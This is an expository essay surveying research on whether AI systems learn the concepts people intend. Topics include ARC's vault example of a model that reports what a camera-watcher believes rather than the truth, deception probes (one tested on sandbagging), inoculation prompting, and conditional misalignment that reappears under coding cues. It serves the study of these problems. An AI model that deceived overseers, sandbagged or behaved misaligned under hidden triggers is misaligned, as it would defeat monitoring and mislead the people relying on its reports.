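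Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* deliberately uses an easy-looking goal, turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems to have an exact definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But suppose the programmers treat atoms as basic, and the machine later discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no item called "carbon atom", so it needs a rule that any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, whatever the number of neutrons. The problem is harder for human welfare, because designers have no exact definition to start from.

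de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. An agent's goal refers to things in its old model, so when it adopts a new one, the goal may no longer be well defined. The agent has to resolve this before it can plan, and de Blanc argues that it needs a definite procedure for doing so.

A clear rule for carrying values from an old model to a new one may still give the wrong answer. Suppose a sorting robot's first model has two kinds of stone, "diamond", worth 1, and "other", worth 0, which it tells apart by how well they conduct heat. Its next model adds moissanite, a different crystal that often passes the same test. One simple rule gives each new kind of stone the average value the old model would have given it. If the old model would have called moissanite a diamond 90 per cent of the time, moissanite is now worth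 0.9. The robot can plan again, but an owner who wanted diamonds would have valued moissanite at 0, and one who wanted sparkle might have valued it at 1.

People's goals usually survive changes in how they understand the world. People who learn chemistry still want dinner, because hunger and taste don't depend on a theory of food. This suggests that a machine's goals could be tied to something more stable than its current theory of the world. But taste can be a poor guide to nutrition, as artificial sweeteners show, so a stable signal may still track the wrong category.

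### Two ways to answer a question about a vault

In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a network that predicts what cameras will see, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. In an example from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the cameras may still show a diamond in a vault after it has been stolen. The network may well represent the theft, since it needs to work out what is happening to predict the picture. The difficulty is training it to report what it represents.

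The obvious method is to train the system to answer questions, using cases where people know the truth. On those cases, two rules give the same answers:

- Report what is in the vault.
- Report what a person watching the cameras would believe is in the vault.

The two rules differ only when someone has faked the camera footage so well that the people labelling the examples can't tell. If the trainers discover one such trick, such as a photograph taped over a lens, and add correctly labelled examples of it, they eliminate the second rule. They don't eliminate a third, which reports what a person who knows about taped photographs would believe. ARC considered a series of richer training sets in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a case where it fails. ARC concluded that none of these datasets solved the problem. It describes the core difficulty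 as learning to translate between a machine's model of the world and a person's.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says that a system in this position has no reason to prefer either rule and might as well flip a coin. The training answers alone favor neither rule, but inductive bias also affects the outcome. The truthful rule could be simpler if the machine's model resembles ours, since a short translation may be enough, but if the model is very different, imitating a human observer might be easier than translating. ARC's argument therefore shows that good answers in training do not guarantee truthful ones later, but it does not show that untruthful ones are likely.

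### Do matching concepts come apart under pressure?

A planner can make the problem worse because it picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose a machine's category of good plans agrees with ours on all but 100 of a million possible plans. The machine would misjudge a randomly chosen plan only once in 10,000 times. But if the 100 misjudged plans score highest, the planner will pick one of them every time, while if they are spread evenly through the scores, its choice is no riskier than a random one.

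The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* holds that similar learners under similar pressures arrive at similar concepts. It notes that people and image classifiers agree about ordinary pictures of apples, but an adversarial example can make a classifier confidently label as a toaster what people see as an apple. Searching for the most apple-like picture possible also produces something that doesn't match the human concept. The essay warns that human and machine concepts of goodness might likewise agree in ordinary cases but diverge when a powerful system optimises for one of them.

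The same essay gives a reason to think the mismatch depends on how people build the classifier. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers to copies of a picture at several resolutions. Attacks on these classifiers had to make changes that people could understand. One attack, for example, made an elephant count as a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. This is encouraging for pictures, which people can check by looking, but they can't check most consequences of a complicated plan that way.

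The main reply to all these arguments is that language models already have human concepts because they learn from human text, rather than starting from an alien model of the world. Turner argued this about the smiley faces. The essay agrees that systems trained on human data should acquire concepts such as "money", "smile" and "promise". A designer would then only have to find the model's existing concept of "diamond" and make it guide the system's actions, rather than define "diamond" in terms of particles.

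That makes ontology identification look much easier for today's models than it did in 2011. The reply is weaker for a system that keeps learning from experiments or rewards and forms concepts that are not in the text. It also doesn't settle which human concept a system will use, since "what is in the vault" and "what the guard believes is in the vault" are both human concepts. Emergent misalignment illustrates the same limit. If Wang and colleagues are right, it is so easy to produce because the model already has a concept of a badly behaved speaker.

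### Do deception probes recognise new kinds of lie?

If a model has a concept of deception, a probe might detect when the model is lying without anyone having to ask it. The probe would have to work on lies unlike those it was trained on, and the evidence that probes can do this is mixed. The usual measure is again AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers from a small Qwen model about one subject, such as capital cities, and tested it on others, such as chemical symbols. The probe reached an AUC of 1.000 at the best layers. But each subject had only twelve facts, and the responses shared a template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A fairer test would vary the form of the lie as well as its subject.

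Deception probes often do become less reliable when the style of the text changes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that ordinary probes on Google's Gemma 3 models were fragile, and attributes this to narrow training data. Probes trained on a wider range of styles reached an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. This is a large improvement, but a familiar kind of lie in a new style is still easier to detect than a new kind of lie.

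Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested probes on three new deception datasets. The directions that a probe weighted most heavily seemed to track surface features of its training data. A small set of other directions transferred almost as well as a probe trained on the new data. To find such directions, they had a language model read the examples that activated each direction most and least, and judge whether that direction looked like a general sign of deception. Selecting directions this way closed 78 per cent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best possible one in a test about reporting insider trading, but only 25 per cent in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

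Deception may not be a single category inside these models. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), a single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by up to 0.108. The 0.108 figure is an upper limit because the team chose the probes after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and use a probe for each.

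These results are about dishonesty and don't establish how well probes for harmful intentions would work on new cases. The deception probes also all depend on examples that researchers could label. In ARC's vault scenario, nobody has recognised the most important lie, so nobody could have included it in the training or test set.

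## Can learned categories be brought into line with intended ones?

The simplest way to correct a learned category is to label an example it gets wrong. In the sixteen-picture example, one picture of a tank under a clear sky, labelled "yes", was enough to single out "tank". But somebody had to think of that picture, which is hard if nobody suspects the network is responding to the weather. Some methods search for such pictures automatically, while others are meant to change what the network learns without needing them.

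### Asking about the pictures that divide classifiers

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several rival classifiers and then ask a person to choose between them. In their example, a network trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand might sort by animal or by background. The label on one picture of a cow in the desert would show which is right.

The DivDis method gives one network several final classifiers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled pictures, and the heads must be as independent of each other as possible on a second, unlabelled set of pictures from the setting where people will use the network. The program ranks these unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree on them, a person labels the top few, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right.

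The method aims for independence rather than disagreement because two heads could disagree on every picture while using the same cue, if one always gave the opposite answer to the other. It measures dependence by mutual information, the number of bits of information that one head's answer provides about another's. Suppose the unlabelled set contains all sixteen tank pictures. "Tank" and "cloudy" agree on eight and disagree on eight, so knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other, and their mutual information is 0. "Tank" and "tank and cloudy" share 0.31 bits. Two heads would therefore tend to become a tank detector and a cloud detector, and a label on any of the eight unseen pictures would show which one was intended.

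With three heads, one for each surviving category, the choice of picture matters more. All eight unseen pictures split the heads two to one, so they tie in the ranking. If the person labels a picture of a tank in sunshine "yes", only "tank" remains. If the person instead labels a picture of a cloudy sky without a tank "no", both "tank" and "tank and cloudy" remain, so they would have to answer a second question.

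In one of the hardest tests, every waterbird in the training photographs was against water and every landbird against land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4 per cent for DivDis, compared with 36.0 per cent for the better of two ordinarily trained classifiers. The team usually used 16 labels to find the better head, but one was enough in a task that paired digits with pictures of vehicles. A person could also choose a head without labelling anything, by looking at maps of which part of the picture each one relied on.

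How well DivDis works depends heavily on the mix of unlabelled pictures. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that it did best when the shortcut gave the right answer for half of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix moved away from a method's ideal. Having too many pictures on which the shortcut fails can be as harmful as having too few. If the unlabelled set held only the eight unseen tank pictures, "tank" and "cloudy" would disagree on all of them, so each answer could be predicted from the other, and DivDis would steer its heads away from this pair. A rival method that simply rewards disagreement works best in that case, but designers who don't know the shortcut can't tell which case they are in.

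Inductive bias still affects which rival categories appear. Benoit and colleagues found that moving from the best network design and earlier training to the second best could lower performance by up to 20 points, and that using more than two heads didn't meaningfully help. If no head has learned the intended category, a person's answers can't select it. The person must also know the right answer, so the method can't work in ARC's vault example, where the camera footage fools everyone.

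### Teaching a network what people find similar

Another remedy is to give the network more information about human categories than labels contain. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes an odd-one-out trial with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because the models give more weight to background colour and texture. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used human choices of this kind to retrain vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025).

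The obvious approach would be to train the models directly on the THINGS choices described earlier. But these cover only a few thousand images, and Lampinen and Greff report that powerful models quickly overfit to them and forget many of their other skills. The team therefore used the human choices to build a much larger synthetic set, called AligNet, in three steps:

1. They froze a large vision model and trained only an adjustment to its representations, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, so that similarities between the adjusted representations predicted human choices. The training matched how divided people were as well as which answer won. A penalty kept *W* close to a simple rescaling, so that near neighbours stayed near each other.
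2. They used this "teacher" to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into clusters, and drew millions of trios with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave each pair in a trio a probability of being the most similar.
3. They fine-tuned other vision models, the "students", until their own similarities gave much the same probabilities. Another penalty kept the students' weights near their starting values.

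Suppose the teacher's similarity is 2 for the fox and cat and 1 for each pair that includes the starfish. Its probability for the fox and cat is then e² / (e² + e + e), or 0.58, and its probability for each of the other pairs is 0.21. If the student's similarity is instead 2 for the fox and starfish and 1 for the other pairs, its probability for the fox and cat is only 0.21, so training moves the student's representations of the fox and cat closer together.

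To test the students, the team collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table shows the percentage of trios on which models agreed with the majority, and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of trio | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
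| Category boundaries | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest gains were on broad categories, where the weakest model had started barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. MPI CBS's *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), a statement from one of the Max Planck institutes involved, reports an improvement of up to 93.5 per cent. This figure is relative, and the low starting point explains its size. Scoring above the human level means only that the model predicted the typical answer better than one person's choice did. People agreed on most of the boundary trios, so few of these can have involved truly borderline cases such as a toy gun.

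The students also did better on ordinary tasks. When they learned each class from a single labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Human similarity judgements therefore seem to contain information that helps a model handle new pictures. Models trained in different ways also became much more similar to each other, but this happened because they shared a teacher, so it is not evidence that they had discovered categories in nature.

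AligNet contains millions of answers, but the human information in it comes from choices about 1,854 objects. The teacher matched 61.7 per cent of held-out human choices, where the maximum possible was 66.7 per cent, and its errors pass to every student. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context or for differences between people or cultures. A more human-like representation also doesn't determine which category guides behaviour. For example, the camera encodes smiles but responds to open eyes.

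### Images at four resolutions

Designers can try to make a network ignore patterns that people ignore, instead of teaching it what people find similar. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) uses a method inspired by human eyes, which make constant small movements and see an object at varying sharpness. A program takes a picture 32 pixels wide, shrinks copies of it to 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarges them again. It adds random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour to the original and each copy, and the network classifies them all together.

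Fort and Lakshminarayanan also combined the classifications from several layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's classification from dog to car often leaves those of earlier layers unchanged. They tested the system with attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. It classified about 72 per cent of pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Attacks on the system tended to look meaningful to people, like the green, spiky elephant in the last section. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model with this property will be hard to fool.

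Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, repeated the test with stronger attacks of the same size. Accuracy fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. The system's randomness and its way of combining layers had kept the standard test from finding its weak points. (The first version of this re-test allowed changes that were too large. Fort found the error, and these are the corrected figures.)

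Some of the successful changes were recognisable, such as traces of a dog on a picture of a cat, but others were not. Training at several resolutions therefore changed what many attacks look like, but the network remained sensitive to faint patterns. The attacks that make sense to people are only the ones that one search happened to find, so they are much weaker evidence of human-like categories than they first appeared.

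Zhang and colleagues say that defences supported only by tests have a long record of failure, except for those based on adversarial training. Adversarial training creates adversarial examples as the network learns and trains it to label them correctly. Like random brightening in the tank story, it protects against a kind of change that designers have specified in advance.

### Telling a model to misbehave during training

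Fine-tuning a language model raises the same problem as labelling pictures, because the model may learn a broader lesson from the examples than developers want. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses concept ablation during fine-tuning. If *d* is a direction of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, the method replaces each of the model's internal representations *h* with *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*, so that training can't use the concept. Developers first have to find the right direction, and removing directions can also block the lesson they want, as it did in Nadaf's experiment.

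In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) change the training prompts instead. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then answered other questions in the same way. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example but left it out of the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals, the model still often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

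Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which leaves training with less to change. Suppose a model would begin an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 normally and 0.95 after the instruction. Training penalises it by −log₂ of that probability, which is 6.6 bits without the instruction and 0.07 bits with it. With the instruction, training therefore puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish more in general, but the model still has to learn to use capitals.

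Two further experiments support this. An instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour did not work. The team also taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

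The same method works against emergent misalignment. When the team put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code, the fine-tuned model still wrote insecure code but gave almost no harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method needs no extra data or access to the model's internals, and Anthropic has used it in training its production models.

Later tests show that the broad category can remain and reappear when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first studied a more familiar remedy, diluting bad examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when a prompt asked it to format its answer as Python code.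 Even after further training on 10,000 good examples, models trained on insecure code could still misbehave when prompts contained coding cues.

Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Harmless prompts with the same form as the training instruction could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had already found that the prompt "You write secure code" had this effect. Training the model on answers it had written itself, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

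In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested which prompts bring the behaviour back. Their inoculated versions of a small Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time by default and 48.1 per cent when the researchers restored the instruction to be evil. Some of that rise may be simple obedience to the instruction, so the results from milder prompts are better evidence. A prompt about giving unusual tips, for example, also increased misalignment.

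Kwon and colleagues then compared the model's internal numbers just before it answered with the average for its training examples. The closer the two were, the more misaligned answers a prompt tended to produce, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller of two models and 0.77 in the larger. For similarity of wording, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. They chose the layer with the highest correlation, which biases the comparison in favour of the internal measure, and they don't claim that internal similarity causes the behaviour to return. But the result suggests that when a prompt people see as the opposite of the training instruction acts as a trigger, it may be because the model represents the two similarly.

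An invented word does not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a new marker to confine bad behaviour to texts that contained it. All three other prompts tested raised misalignment without the marker, and English synonyms for it often did too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes another repair, which restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt. The paper also tests the model on paraphrases and indirect prompts. These tests matter because developers don't know everything the model treats as similar to the instruction they used.

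### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model bases its decisions only on concepts that people have named. Experts list the concepts and label them in the training data. The model estimates each concept from a network's representation and then calculates its decision from these estimates. A pneumonia detector, for example, might score an X-ray for fluid and cloudy patches and combine the two scores. A doctor could see which score led to a pneumonia diagnosis and correct it if it was wrong. The list of concepts would not include the metal tokens that revealed an X-ray's hospital.

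The hospital could still influence the decision, because each named concept is also a learned category. The network might partly estimate "cloudy patches" by recognising where the X-ray came from. A bottleneck also makes a model less accurate if the list of concepts leaves out something relevant. Some designs add a second path around the bottleneck, which restores accuracy but lets the model use unnamed cues.

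In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect that a concept is missing. They imagine a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to rise whenever the other falls. But someone who dives towards the Earth's centre gets closer to both poles at once, which the traveller cannot explain without a third concept, depth.

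To find such a concept, the researchers train an unrestricted network on the same task and use a sparse autoencoder to extract candidate directions from its representation. They take two known concepts and one candidate, mark each pair as moving in the same direction (+) or in opposite directions (−), and multiply the three signs. The two distances move in opposite directions, and depth moves opposite to both, so all three signs are negative and so is their product. The researchers call this contradiction concept frustration. On a flat Earth, depth would be unrelated to either distance, so there would be no contradiction.

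The signs come from a measure of similarity that counts only differences relevant to the task. The sign for two directions *q* and *d* is the sign of *q* · *Fd*, where *F* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)*gg*ᵀ over cases near the unrestricted network's decision boundary, *p* is the network's probability of answering "yes", and *g* is the direction that raises its score fastest. In 50 simulations of each world, frustration was significantly higher on the round Earth than on the flat one by this measure (p-value 0.005), but the difference was not significant by ordinary geometric similarity (p-value 0.118). This is modest evidence that the new measure is better, since a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ much.

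The measure also fails to detect some missing concepts. If *g* pointed the same way in every case, each similarity would have the sign of (*q* · *g*)(*d* · *g*). The product of the three similarities would then contain every factor twice, so it could never be negative. The measure would therefore miss a concept that adds the same amount to the score everywhere, however important that concept was.

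Parisini and colleagues report that they also detected frustration in real language and vision tasks, and that adding the missing concept rearranged the model's representation of the others. This lets people revise their list of concepts, but someone still has to work out what the new direction means. In the example, the researchers already knew it was depth. Elsewhere, experts would face the same difficulties as anyone trying to name the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

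### What human categories leave out

Bringing a machine's categories closer to ours can remove useful distinctions. A list of cancer signs written by experts in 2020 would not have included tumour cells close to fat, so a bottleneck built on that list could not have used the pattern. A chess program that had to group positions as grandmasters do might never have found the moves that grandmasters later learned from. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly say that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable, because human judgement has its own flaws.

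Comparing a model restricted to the human list of concepts with an unrestricted one can show how much accuracy the restriction loses. But if the unrestricted model is more accurate, it may have learned either a useful new concept or a shortcut, such as recognising the hospital. Designers should therefore check that it is still more accurate in other hospitals before adding anything to the list.

Agreement in a test is also limited evidence that a remedy has worked. Suppose a corrected classifier agrees with people on all of 1,000 randomly chosen cases. A classifier that disagreed with them on 0.3 per cent of such cases, or 3,000 in a million, would still get this result about one time in twenty. The test provides even less evidence about kinds of case it didn't include. For example, a test that didn't ask for Python code would have missed the problem in the models that misbehaved only when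 asked for it.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan make the same distinction between agreement on most cases, which ordinary tests measure, and agreement on all of them, which requires a search for exceptions. Muttenthaler and colleagues took a step toward such a search by asking people about cases where a model trained on AligNet disagreed with a comparison model. Every participant sided more often with the AligNet model. A harder test would use toy guns, wolf hybrids and other borderline cases unlike anything in the original human choices.
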